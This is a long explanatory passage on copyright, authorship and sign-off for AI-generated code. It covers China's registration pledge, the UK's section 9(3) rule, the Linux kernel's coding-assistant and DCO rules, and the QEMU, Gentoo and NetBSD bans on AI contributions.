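The same article describes a stricter approach by the Copyright Protection Center of China, which registers software. Since 15 March 2026, applicants have had to copy out by hand a pledge that a human developed the software independently, "without the use of AI to develop or write code". A false pledge can put them on a dishonesty list and affect their personal credit record. Copyright in China does not depend on registration, but the major Android app stores require a registration certificate, and ten certificates can help a company qualify for a lower tax rate.

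The Center was responding to agencies that used AI to mass-produce applications, but the pledge, read literally, also excludes a developer who accepted one line from an autocomplete tool. That developer could own the program's copyright and still be unable to register it truthfully. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, lets applicants disclaim the generated part. If someone signs the Chinese pledge and later produces prompt logs to prove a creative contribution, the other side could use those logs as evidence that the pledge was false.

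### Records a developer could keep

Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on Zhou's case, advised creators to leave "traces of the process" and listed prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of what they selected and modified. Most of these have equivalents in software:

| Record | What it can help to prove | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design notes and diagrams that predate the first prompt | The developer had a design of their own | The generated code may not follow it |
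| Dated prompts and the tool's replies | Which decisions the developer made and which the tool made | They may show that the tool made most of them |
| Model version, settings and seed | The developer's inputs led to this output | Many hosted tools will not give the same output twice |
| Rejected versions, with reasons | The developer had criteria and applied them | Selection alone did not satisfy the Munich court |
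| Separate commits for generated code and manual edits | Which lines the developer wrote | Git relies on the developer to separate them honestly |

The developer needs to save these records while working. A coding agent can easily summarise a finished session or infer a plausible prompt from a finished file, but a summary written for a lawsuit would resemble the description that Zhou offered. The original session log is more useful, especially if its dates match the commits. The log should distinguish the developer's instructions from any that the agent gave itself, since only the developer's can support a claim to authorship.

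It is also useful to record the reasons for a choice. If a developer rejects an agent's single large module and asks for three smaller ones, the log shows a decision about structure, but a court may still ask whether performance required it. A short note written at the time would help to show that the choice was free if it said that both versions ran equally fast and that the developer preferred the second because it was easier to read.

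## The United Kingdom's rule for computer-generated works

British law has a rule that seems not to require the creative choices that users of image generators failed to prove in the Munich and Zhangjiagang cases. If a computer generates a work with no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. The rule covers literary works, which in Britain include computer programs. On its face, it could make a developer the author of code that has no author under American law. But lawyers disagree about whether the rule protects anything, and the government has proposed removing it.

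### What the 1988 Act provides

Lord Young, then trade secretary, told Parliament that the bill was "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to try to deal with artificial intelligence. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him and lists other material the rule was meant to cover, such as weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists). People thought this material was valuable, but it did not clearly qualify for ordinary copyright.

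Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author", so section 9(3) applies only as a fallback. If the code reflects the developer's own creative choices, the developer is its author under the ordinary rules.

The definition is hard to apply to a patch that a person and an AI system wrote together. In the backup patch discussed earlier, the developer wrote 80 lines and an AI system generated 120. If a court treats the 120 lines as a separate work, that work has no human author and section 9(3) can apply. If it treats the whole patch as one work, that work has a human author, and the generated lines are arguably outside the rule.

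The protection is also weaker than ordinary copyright. It lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, and the author gets no moral rights, such as the right to be named (Authors Alliance, *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, 2025). Ordinary copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Neither difference matters much for code, because hardly anyone will want to copy a patch after 50 years, and even under ordinary copyright the Act gives programmers no right to be named as the author of a program.

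### Three disputes about who the author was

*Express Newspapers v. Liverpool Daily Post* (1985) predates the rule. The Express group gave out cards with five letters each and printed grids of 25 letters that readers could search for a winning sequence. The Liverpool paper reprinted the winning sequences and argued that they had no author because a computer had produced them. Mr Justice Whitford disagreed: "The computer was no more than the tool". He compared the argument to claiming that a pen is the author of what someone writes with it.

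Whitford's comparison of the computer to a pen does not settle whether the author is the programmer or the user. Guadamuz, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on IP Policy*, a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, thinks the spirit of the law favours the programmer but accepts that the ambiguity persists. He also quotes a committee on copyright reform, chaired by Whitford in the 1970s, which said that the author was whoever "devised the instructions and originated the data" used to control the computer. With a coding agent, different people may do these two things, since the user writes the prompt and the AI company collected the training data.

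Authors Alliance identifies only one ruling on section 9(3), *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), which concerned a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money. Its designer, a Mr Jones, had drawn the table, balls and cue and written a program that combined the drawings into frames during play. Mr Justice Kitchin held that either Jones or his program had created the frames. If the program had, Jones was still their author under section 9(3), because he had devised the look of the game and the rules for generating each frame, and had written the program. The player affected the frames by turning a knob and pressing a button, but Kitchin held that he had made none of the necessary arrangements and had only played the game.

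In a later case, both sides relied on section 9(3). Andrew Mitchell, a British developer, had written a program that charted the risk and price of financial options. He and Daniel Sheridan, who taught options trading in Chicago, fell out and went to court over Sheridan's use of the charts. Mitchell claimed to be the charts' author because he wrote the software. Sheridan answered that any creativity came from the user, who chose which option to display and for what period. City Law Forum's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works (CGW) in THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2024) notes that the point was on the list of issues for trial.

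The trial judge preferred Mitchell as the author, whose algorithms had determined most of each image. On appeal, Sheridan no longer disputed that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original, so the court in *THJ v Sheridan* (Arnold, 2023) did not have to choose between programmer and user. It held that the charts were original and that Mitchell was their author. However, the patent attorneys D Young & Co point out that protection can be narrow where an interface involves little creative input.

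Jones and Mitchell both designed what appeared on the screen, so neither case closely matches one involving a general-purpose AI system whose maker has never heard of the project it is used for.

### The prompter, the employer and the AI company

Suppose an employee in London gives a coding agent a bug report, leaves it to work for an hour and submits the resulting patch unchanged. The company that developed the AI can argue that it built the program that generated the patch, as Jones did, but it decided nothing about this patch, whereas Jones drew the balls and decided how the cue moved. Guadamuz similarly points out that Microsoft does not own everything people write in Word. The AI company may not want the copyright either. OpenAI, for example, told the British government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs".

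The UK Government thinks the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt". Its opinion does not bind the courts, but it fits the wording of the Act, which does not require arrangements to be creative. Choosing the repository, starting the agent and rerunning it when a test fails are arrangements in the ordinary sense of the word, although they would count for little in Washington or Munich because they do little to determine the text of the code. An opponent could compare the employee to the player in *Nova*, whose actions also affected the output. However, the player could only call up pictures that Jones had prepared, while the employee decided to have a patch written and chose its purpose.

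The argument for the employer comes from the law on films and sound recordings. The 1988 Act originally used the same phrase about "arrangements" to identify their authors, and The IPKat's *Generative AI, originality, and the potential role of contract* (2024) reports that decisions in that field have tended to favour whoever financed or organised the activity. A company that pays for the agent, connects it to its repositories and assigns the bug both finances and organises the work. Its claim is strongest when the agent runs overnight without anyone prompting it.

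For most employees, the choice between employee and employer makes little practical difference, because British law makes the employer the first owner of what an employee writes in the course of the job. The employee remains the author, unlike in American law. The choice matters more if the employee uses the company's paid account for a weekend hobby project. The employee is probably the author then, because paying for a general subscription is very different from arranging for a particular patch to be written. But no British court has decided this, so the project would have to accept some uncertainty.

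### Does the code still have to be original?

Section 9(3) identifies the author, but section 1 of the same Act protects only original works. In 1988, English courts treated a work as original if enough skill and labour had gone into it. They now use the EU test, under which the author must have made free and creative choices. Arnold confirmed that this test is more demanding and that the trial judge in Mitchell's case had wrongly used the old one.

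A work with no human author seems to have nobody who could make creative choices. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Contradictions of computer generated works protection* (2023) therefore describes the Act's "curious failure" to protect computer-generated works. If this is right, no code can be both original and computer-generated, because code that reflects a person's creative choices has a human author and code that reflects none is not original.

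Defenders of the rule point out that Parliament knew the author might contribute nothing creative. In the 1988 debates, Lord Beaverbrook said that the person making the arrangements "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". According to The IPKat, Guadamuz and other academics think this suggests that section 9(3) is an exception to the originality requirement, while Patrick Goold thinks computer-generated works must still be original. The government acknowledges an apparent contradiction but doubts that a court would say the section can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. Parliament's intention is a good reason to think the rule protects something, but it doesn't help a court decide which works qualify.

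In his submission, Guadamuz argues for treating authorship and originality separately, with the statute determining who the author is and courts deciding case by case whether the work is original. He thinks that training a model, choosing its inputs and selecting from its outputs could involve enough intellectual creation for the work to be original. But he would give no protection to someone who typed an opening sentence into a website running GPT-2, an early text generator, and pressed a button. The London employee's patch would probably not be protected for the same reason.

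Another problem with this approach is that a user whose selections are creative enough to make the output original looks like an ordinary human author, and section 178 then excludes the work from the rule for computer-generated works. Guadamuz's argument is more convincing for people who put their creative effort into building a specialised generator and leave the individual outputs to it, which few users of a general coding agent do.

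A court could instead ask whether the same code would have been original if a person had written it. On this reading, a two-thousand-line scheduler could qualify, but the two-line leap-year function could not. This reading has some support, because Arnold described the test as objective and treated the work itself as key evidence. But he was judging choices that Mitchell had made. To apply the test to generated code, a court would have to give legal weight to choices that no person made. Parliament may have intended this when it assigned an author to these works.

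### The proposal to remove the rule

The government considered removing the rule in a consultation that began in 2021, and decided the next year to keep it. It opened another consultation in December 2024. Fewer than half of the 11,520 respondents answered the questions about computer-generated works. Of those who answered them in the online survey, 78 percent opposed keeping the current protection. Many feared that machine output would flood the market. Few AI companies commented in detail.

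Others wanted Parliament to change the rule. Some respondents proposed a shorter right of between two and ten years, modelled on the protection for sound recordings. *Submission* (2025), a consultation response in the University of Auckland's research archive, argued that section 9(3) should be amended to cover generative AI directly because such systems are more than tools but not fully creative. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) argued for repeal, based on the lobbying and drafting behind the 1988 rule.

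In its report of 18 March 2026, the UK Government found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection. It also doubted that people need an incentive to produce material that now costs little to generate. It proposed to keep monitoring the rule's use and to remove the rule unless evidence of its value appears. Ordinary copyright would continue to cover work that people create with AI assistance.

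At the end of 2026, section 9(3) is still in force and the proposal to remove it has no date. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) likewise treats the section 178 definition as current law. On 13 October 2026, the chair of the Commons culture committee asked the responsible minister which department now led on AI and copyright, and wrote that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Her questions covered digital replicas, labelling and licensing, but not computer-generated works.

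If the rule were removed, British courts would still have to decide when a prompter is an ordinary author. The law firm Proskauer says the government's report does not resolve this for "vibe-coded" applications, which people build mainly by prompting. Guadamuz suggested in October 2026 that the law might not need to change, because the tools for protecting generated software could already exist. His concern was the amount of commercial code that would otherwise be in the public domain. The government's evidence that few people rely on section 9(3) does not fully address this concern, because a software company has no reason to mention the rule until somebody copies its code.

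### Ireland and other countries with similar rules

Ireland and New Zealand copied the British provision, as Goold records in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (2021). The UK Government says that India and Hong Kong have similar rules, and that courts abroad have barely tested them either. The objection about originality is harder to answer in Ireland than in Britain, because Irish courts must follow the EU's Court of Justice, while the higher British courts have been free since Brexit to depart from its earlier decisions.

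### Contributors in London and New York

Suppose a contributor in London and another in New York each have an agent write a module for the same copyleft project, and both commit the code unchanged. Whether each module has an author in law depends more on where somebody copies the code than on where it was written. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a country generally applies its own law when someone claims protection there, and it treats foreign authors like its own.

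If a company distributes both modules in a closed-source product in Britain, an English court that gave effect to section 9(3) could treat both contributors as authors and enforce the project's licence. An American court would probably find no copyright in either module if the company distributed the same product in the United States. American courts sometimes use foreign law to decide who owns a foreign work, but that helps only if American law recognises a copyright in it. Mitchell's dispute also involved both countries, as his side complained that the Chicago defendants had communicated the charts to the public in the UK.

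The project should therefore be careful about labelling generated files as public domain. The label may be correct in the United States, but British users could still need a licence. Keeping the project's usual licence notice on these files gives those users permission if section 9(3) does protect the files.

The British rule can also make a sign-off riskier. If section 9(3) makes the employer the author of generated code, the London contributor needs its permission to submit the code, whereas no employer could claim copyright in code that had no author. A contributor who used a company account should get the employer's permission in writing before certifying the DCO, even for lines that an American court would not protect.

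## The Linux kernel: a human signs and the tool is disclosed

If the contributors in London and New York sent their modules to the Linux kernel, they would have to follow the same rules, even though their countries' copyright laws differ. A person has to sign off on each patch and take responsibility for it, and should tell reviewers if a tool wrote a meaningful part of it. The kernel's developers put these rules in writing in early 2026. They have since changed how contributors disclose the tool, but AI agents are still not allowed to sign off on patches.

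### From the 2025 proposals to a written rule

A July 2025 proposal by Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs* would have required contributors to disclose automatically generated code in the commit message. Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation doubted that this was right, since developers had long added auto-formatted code, documentation and unit tests generated by other tools without having to disclose it.

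In November, filesystem developer Jeff Layton mentioned that he had used Anthropic's Claude Code for the "first approximation" of a patch and then fixed several things it had missed. He didn't know whether he had to attribute this. Neil Brown replied that a developer who understands a change and can defend it as if they had written it does not need to credit their "fancy text editor". Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and would therefore handle any written rule, moved the exchange into its own thread, *LLM disclosure* (Corbet, 2025).

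Three days later, Torvalds wrote that the rule should not "treat AI as anything special at all". Kernel developers had long used Coccinelle, a program that rewrites C code by pattern. He wanted contributors to identify any tool-assisted patch and explain how they used the tool.

Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, was meanwhile drafting instructions for AI tools. Under his November draft, agents "MUST" add a tag naming the tool. At the Maintainers Summit late that year, he pushed for a common position. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed on human accountability and disclosure, and did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it.

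Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first put the text in the kernel's README. Corbet objected that the README was for humans and that this kind of material would only grow, so Levin moved it to a separate file. Corbet offered to apply the new version "if nobody screams", and later reported no objections. *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* dates Levin's patch to 23 December 2025 and Torvalds's merge to 10 February 2026. Press reports presented the rule as new in April because it shipped with Linux 7.0 that month.

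### What the document requires

The Linux 7.1 version of the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* starts with licensing. All code must be compatible with "GPL-2.0-only", meaning version 2 of the GNU General Public License without the option of using a later version. Code that nobody owns meets this requirement because it carries no conditions that could conflict with the licence. The requirement matters when a model reproduces somebody's protected code, whose licence may conflict with it. The Free Software Foundation, for example, considers the terms of the Apache 2.0 licence incompatible with version 2.

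Contributors must also use appropriate SPDX identifiers, the short labels that state each file's licence. A wholly AI-generated file may have no copyright in the United States for that licence to cover.

The document's strictest rule is that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." It explains that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). It cites no law for this, but the DCO is a first-person statement about what someone knows and has the right to do, and the kernel's maintainers want a person to answer for it. Git can't enforce the ban. If an agent runs `git commit -s` on a developer's computer, Git adds the developer's name, and the line looks exactly like one the developer added deliberately.

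The human submitter is responsible for:

- reviewing all AI-generated code;
- ensuring compliance with the licensing requirements;
- adding their own sign-off to certify the DCO;
- taking full responsibility for the contribution.

The submitter can review and sign the code, but whether it complies with the licensing requirements may depend on where the model got it, which the submitter often cannot find out.

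The original rule also said that contributions "should" include an Assisted-by tag, a softer word than the "MUST" in Levin's draft. Suppose Dana Holt, the programmer from the earlier example, had used an AI tool to correct a leap-year test in the kernel. Her commit might have looked like this:

```
Author: Dana Holt <dana@example.com>

    calendar: fix leap-year test for century years

    The test treated 1900 as a leap year. Accept a century
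    year only if it is divisible by 400.

    Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus sparse
    Signed-off-by: Dana Holt <dana@example.com>
    Signed-off-by: Piotr Lis <piotr@example.org>
```

The tag names the tool, then the model version, then any specialised analysis tools, such as sparse, which checks C code for certain errors. Contributors did not list ordinary tools such as git or a compiler. The tag's stated purpose was to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process". Holt's tag therefore does not make the model an author or disclaim copyright in any part of the patch. It also does not show whether the tool wrote the code or only the explanation above it.

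### How the kernel shortened the tag and then dropped it

On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed replacing the names of AI tools with "Assisted-by: LLM". He complained that the git history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and that nobody could explain how knowing the model helped the kernel. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, because most people outside the core group ignored it and it brought in "undefined legal status", a concern he did not explain further.

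Layton, whose disclosure had helped start the discussion, then proposed removing the tag altogether, for much the same reasons. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected. He said the tag was already useful in his subsystems because he reviewed patches differently when he knew a model had helped. He did not care which model it was and told Layton to "make up a name", in a message quoted in a later reply.

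Others in the thread disagreed about why so many contributors left the tag out. Corbet thought ignorance of the rule was one of the biggest reasons. One patch, *[PATCH] docs*, proposed adding a notice to the general submission guide that omitting the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work". Another participant, replying to a question about enforcement, said it was impossible because a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. Theodore Ts'o supported a shorter tag because some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public.

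Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* was nervous about applying Brauner's change without a consensus. At least one maintainer was already stripping the tags out of patches, and Corbet asked whether the shorter form would stop this. Ryabitsev suggested a more informative version, "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would have recorded what the model did without naming the model, but he did not ask Corbet to include it. Brauner's wording was adopted, and by August it was in the development copy of the Linux kernel documentation.

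In October Levin, who had written the original rule, proposed removing the shorter tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), his figures showed that about 10 percent of the 18,533 non-merge commits to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, though developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. If so, reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag, though the tag was still informative when present. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that the kernel should also ban compilers and make developers write assembly code to prove that they understand their programs.

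*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the removal as decided on 15 October, but Linuxiac noted a day later that nobody had merged it yet. By early November, the published Linux kernel documentation no longer contained the tag or the section on attribution. The ban on AI sign-offs and the submitter's four responsibilities were unchanged.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. According to the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that this information could go in the cover letter, the e-mail that introduces a set of patches. Git does not store that e-mail with the commits, although a maintainer may copy parts of it into the history. Anyone who later needs to know which patches involved AI may have to search the mailing-list archives, as Torvalds complained of having to do in the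 SCO dispute.

The US duty to disclose AI-generated material applies only to people who register a work. The blogger at LPAR therefore goes too far in arguing that companies will now be able to ignore the kernel's licence because nobody can claim US copyright in a work without identifying its AI-generated parts. The tag never identified individual lines anyway, and removing it does not affect the copyright in decades of human-written code. But a developer who sues over a recent, heavily AI-generated file will have to prove which parts a person wrote, and the commit history will now help less.

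### The guidelines for generated content

A companion document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, is more useful for working out who wrote what. Hansen (2026), who prepared the text for the kernel, says it was written jointly by the Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers that advises the Linux Foundation. In his commit message, in *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst*, he says it contains "no new or unique rules". The document follows Torvalds's advice and covers tools in general.

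The guidelines apply when a "meaningful amount" of a contribution came from a tool and not from anyone who signed it off. They cover a new function written by a chatbot, a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand, and a change description that AI wrote or translated. They do not cover spelling corrections, autocompleted variable names or automatic reformatting. Neither the guidelines nor the US Copyright Office's disclosure threshold specifies a number of lines.

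Contributors can disclose which tools they used, which portions the tools affected and how they tested the result. Under the guidelines, they should include the prompts if a short set produced most of the code, or a summary if the session was longer. The board wanted this information to help reviewers, but it is also close to what the Munich and Beijing courts wanted from people claiming authorship.

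Each maintainer decides what to do with such a patch. They may treat it normally, test it more heavily, review it after human-written work or reject it outright. They may also ask how the model's developers trained it, or suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code. Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit.

### Reading the DCO against AI output

Both documents refer contributors to the DCO, which the kernel has not changed for AI. Whether a contributor can truthfully sign off on AI-generated code therefore depends on clauses that Torvalds and others drafted for code written by people.

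Clause (a) requires the contributor to have created the contribution "in whole or in part". Read strictly, "created" could mean authorship in copyright law, as in *Reid*'s definition of an author. On that reading, a developer who only wrote prompts could not certify clause (a) in the United States, except for any part that the prompts determined closely enough.

The ordinary meaning of "created" fits the certificate better, since under it Holt could sign off her leap-year function without being its author in law. Contributors in London, Beijing and New York also use the same certificate, so if "created" meant copyright authorship, the same sign-off could be true in one country and false in another.

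In the ordinary sense of "created", a developer who rewrites some of an agent's output has clearly created part of the patch. The case is much weaker for a developer who pastes in a bug report and submits the answer unchanged, although people commonly say they "created" a picture with an image generator. The clause also requires the contributor to have the right to submit "it", meaning the whole contribution, including any lines the contributor did not write.

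Clause (b), for contributions based on openly licensed work, cannot literally cover material that nobody owns, because no licence applies to it. Projects faced this problem long before AI. Section 105 of the Copyright Act denies copyright to works of the US government, but National Security Agency employees signed off kernel patches for SELinux, a Linux security module. They could use clause (a) because they had written the code. Someone who submits unowned output from a model cannot always use that clause.

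The clause works better when an agent edits an existing kernel file. The file is then the earlier work, covered by the kernel's licence, and the contributor may submit it with modifications "whether created in whole or in part by me". That phrase seems to assume that the contributor made at least some of the modifications, though a lenient reader could take "whether" to mean that it doesn't matter who made them.

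Clause (b) is a poor fit for code that a model has reproduced from its training data. The words "to the best of my knowledge" help a contributor who checked a known work's licence and got it wrong, but they help much less when the contributor does not know an earlier work exists.

Clause (c) requires that "some other person" certified the patch and passed it on directly, so an agent cannot be the source. Lis, the maintainer who receives Holt's patch, can use this clause if he leaves the patch unmodified. He certifies only that Holt certified it, so his statement remains true even if hers was wrong. Under clause (d), a contributor who includes prompts in the change description agrees to a permanent public record of them, so the prompts should not contain an employer's secrets.

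### Red Hat's argument

Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Linux and has long recommended the DCO, argues that contributors can sign off AI-assisted code. It points out that nobody has ever interpreted the certificate to require every line to be a human developer's creative expression. Red Hat sees the DCO as a matter of responsibility. Contributors who sign off state that they believe they have the right to use the code in a work governed, "as to its copyrighted elements", by an open-source licence, and maintainers can expect them to have taken some care before making that claim.

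The phrase about copyrighted elements answers the objection that nobody can license unprotected code. Source files have always mixed protected and unprotected material, and the licence has only applied to the protected part. Red Hat would therefore leave existing licence notices alone when a contributor adds generated lines. For an entirely AI-generated file, it thinks a copyright and licence notice may be inappropriate until people have contributed enough to make the file copyrightable. This view is in tension with the kernel's use of licence identifiers in its files.

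Red Hat is less convincing when it describes what the contributor believes. In clause (a), the contributor certifies that "I have the right to submit it", with no qualification about knowledge. That qualification appears in clause (b), where it applies to the licence of the earlier work. An honest contributor can therefore make a false statement under clause (a), though good faith may be all that a project can reasonably expect.

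Red Hat also compares concerns about AI output with an older fear that human contributors would hide copied code in open-source projects. It considers that fear unfounded in hindsight and has seen no credible evidence that widely used tools systematically reproduce substantial amounts of their training data. This is relevant to how often copying happens, though Red Hat acknowledges its commercial interest in AI. However, the comparison overlooks that people who accept code copied by a model may not know it was copied. People who copy a function themselves usually do know, so asking them to certify its origin can work.

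### Signing off the 200-line patch

Suppose the developer of the 200-line backup patch submits it to a project that uses the DCO, and her employer has no claim on the code.

| Lines | Did she create them? | May she submit them? | Can the project enforce its licence on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 generated | Not in the ordinary sense | Yes, unless they copy somebody's protected code | Probably not in the United States |
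| 50 original | Yes | Yes | Yes, where they contain original expression |
| 30 rewritten | Yes | Yes, unless they still contain code copied by the tool | Yes, where her rewriting is original |

She can certify clause (a) under Red Hat's reading. She created 80 of the lines, so she created the patch in part. She does not need to be the author of the other 120, because if they copy nobody's work, no one has a right to stop her submitting them. The strict objection that nobody can license unprotected lines would also rule out many ordinary patches with standard error handling, which projects have accepted for twenty years.

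Suppose that 40 of the generated lines closely match a retry module from a company's private code, including protected expression. The contributor reviewed every line, ran the tests and disclosed the tool, but she had no right to submit those 40 lines, so her certification was wrong. Under US law, the project can infringe the company's copyright by distributing them even if nobody knew about the copying. Her sign-off records who made the mistake, but it doesn't transfer the project's liability to her, because the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) contains no promise to pay anyone's losses.

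Suppose a contributor generates a 200-line file from one short prompt and submits it unchanged. The file may copy nothing, in which case nobody has a better right to submit it. But clause (a) fits poorly because the contributor has hardly "created" the file, and so does clause (b) because the file may not build on any licensed work. The Summit's reluctance to accept purely machine-generated patches avoids much of this problem, although the kernel's documents do not give that as a reason for the reluctance.

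Maintainers can apply the kernel's rule in all three cases without deciding who owns the generated lines. The person who takes "full responsibility" is the one maintainers can question and the one who has to fix or withdraw the code. Taking responsibility does not make that person the copyright holder, and the documents do not assign the rights to the submitter, the employer or the AI company. This is enough for accepting a patch, but not for enforcing the kernel's licence on a mostly generated driver, because a court will ask who owns the code.

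Reviewing the code more carefully would not reveal where it came from. A reviewer can see that a lock is missing or that a buffer is too small, but can recognise copied code only by knowing the original. Some tools can flag long matches with existing open-source code, and Red Hat recommends turning that feature on. It can catch some copying, but a search of public code would not find the company's private retry module. AI review has the same limit. Posch reports that the kernel project now runs several advanced models on each patch to weed out one another's false findings, but confirming that the code is correct would not establish its origin.

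## QEMU, Gentoo and NetBSD: projects that refused AI-generated code

The Linux kernel makes the submitter responsible for the licensing of generated code, although the submitter often cannot find out where a model got it. QEMU, an emulator that lets one kind of computer run software built for another, uses the same Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) as the kernel. In June 2025 its developers concluded instead that contributors who cannot find out where the code came from should not sign the certificate. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, and NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, had already refused AI-generated code in 2024. QEMU dropped its complete ban in December 2026 and now accepts small amounts.

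### What each project refused

Gentoo's council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to ban AI-assisted contributions. Górny (2024), the Gentoo developer who had argued for the ban, announced that it is "expressly forbidden to contribute to Gentoo any content" made "with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. The ban covers documentation as well as code. Read literally, "assistance" also covers a patch that a person typed after a chatbot suggested the approach. But the ban applies only to contributions to Gentoo, so Gentoo can still package programs whose developers use AI, such as the Linux kernel.

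The council can revisit the rule if someone makes a case for a tool that poses no "copyright, ethical and quality concerns". A court ruling that settled the copyright questions would not meet that condition by itself.

NetBSD added its rule on AI-generated code to an older rule against committing "tainted" code. Under the older rule, developers who commit somebody else's code must check that its licence permits this, and ask whether the writer was the sole author and whether they copied anything. On 15 May 2024, a developer reported in NetBSD's *misc/58260* (2024) that they had added a paragraph under which code from a large language model "is presumed to be tainted". Nobody may commit such code without "prior written approval by core", the group that runs the project.

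Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) attributes the change to licensing. Code-generating models are trained on millions of lines of other people's code, some of it proprietary or under licences that NetBSD cannot use. The older rule helps explain the presumption. A NetBSD developer can ask a human author where a function came from, but could not rely much on a model's answer. Uncertain ownership matters less to NetBSD, which uses a permissive licence.

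Under its *Code provenance* policy, QEMU declined contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Developers could still use AI to research an algorithm, analyse code or find a bug, provided the patch contained none of its output. They could also propose exceptions on the mailing list, though the page listed none. Bonzini explained in *docs/code-provenance* that an exception would mean only that the project was comfortable with a reasonable contributor's argument for signing the DCO in that situation, and would not "solve the AI copyright problem".

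### Copyright, copying and the cost of review

Two of the projects' reasons concern copyright. Nobody may own the output, in which case a project cannot enforce its licence on it, or somebody else may own it because the model reproduced protected code from its training data. A third reason is that maintainers have to read whatever people send.

Gentoo relied on all of these and added ethical objections, including AI's energy use and its effects on workers, according to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. On quality, Górny conceded that a careful user can get good help from a model but did not trust every contributor to be careful. The policy, quoted in *Gentoo AI Policy* (2025), warns of "an unfair human effort" for those who must find the mistakes. In the same discussion, a programmer who had used AI to contribute to LLVM, a compiler project, called the code terrible and reported more than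 100 review comments on a single submission. This is one person's experience, but it shows how AI can shift work from contributors to reviewers.

QEMU's maintainers have since had this problem with bug reports, which the ban on AI-generated patches did not stop. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, dates a sharp rise in reports to about March 2026, when models became better at diagnosing security faults. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a test program. Bennée eventually worked out that it described a receiving machine that aborts when given corrupted data, but still could not tell whether this was serious.

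### QEMU's argument about the certificate

QEMU based its ban on what a contributor can certify:

1. Every contributor must certify each patch under the DCO.
2. To do this, the contributor "has to fully understand the copyright and license status" of the content.
3. The status of AI output is "ill-defined". Training data commonly includes material under restrictive terms, and even a collection made up entirely of open-source code mixes licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's.
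4. It is therefore unclear how a contributor could comply with clause (b), for work based on licensed earlier work, or clause (c), for work received from another person.
5. The project is not willing or able to take the legal risk, so it declines the patch.

QEMU's *docs*, the commit message that introduced the ban, is blunter about the fourth step than the published rule. It describes a claim to comply with those clauses as "not considered credible", where the rule says "unclear". It also addresses a likely objection, that AI companies tell users they may license the output as they like, by saying that the companies have "an inherent conflict of interest" in promoting that view.

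The second step requires more than the certificate does. No clause requires full understanding, and under clause (b) contributors certify the earlier work's licence only to the best of their knowledge. QEMU is also less strict about human contributions, since a contributor can include a few lines suggested by a reviewer without the reviewer's sign-off if they are too trivial for copyright. QEMU therefore already allowed patches to contain text that nobody owns and the submitter didn't write.

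The fourth step leaves out clause (a), which most developers who work closely with an AI tool would rely on. QEMU could repair the argument by pointing out that clause (a) also requires the right to submit the whole contribution. A developer who cannot trace the generated part has little basis for claiming that right. They may well have it, but they are partly guessing when they certify that they do.

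That version still depends on which copyright problem the developer is guessing about. Only possible copying gives QEMU a reason to doubt a sign-off. If nobody owns the generated lines, QEMU's copyleft licence is weaker, but the contributor's certification isn't false. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, accepted the point about certification in a May 2026 proposal to relax the ban. He wrote that the DCO concerns the legal right to contribute, not "creative expression", which is also Red Hat's reading. He thought the law was converging on no copyright in AI output, but that unintentional copying remained an open question.

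### People copy from memory too

A developer who spent ten years on a proprietary emulator might reproduce one of its functions for QEMU without realising they were remembering it. Their sign-off would be wrong in the same way as a sign-off on AI output that copied existing code. No project bans experienced programmers for this reason, so a critic can fairly ask why the possibility of copying should rule out code from a model.

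One answer, based on NetBSD's rules, is that people can say what they have worked on and whether they consulted other code. They can be mistaken, but they know their own history and can avoid a subsystem that resembles a former employer's. The user of a coding model has usually never seen its training data. Bonzini rejected the idea that careful contributors could solve this, writing that "attentiveness and oversight are not a practical way" to address it. He is right about copied code that nobody in the project has seen before, unless a matching tool happens to find it.

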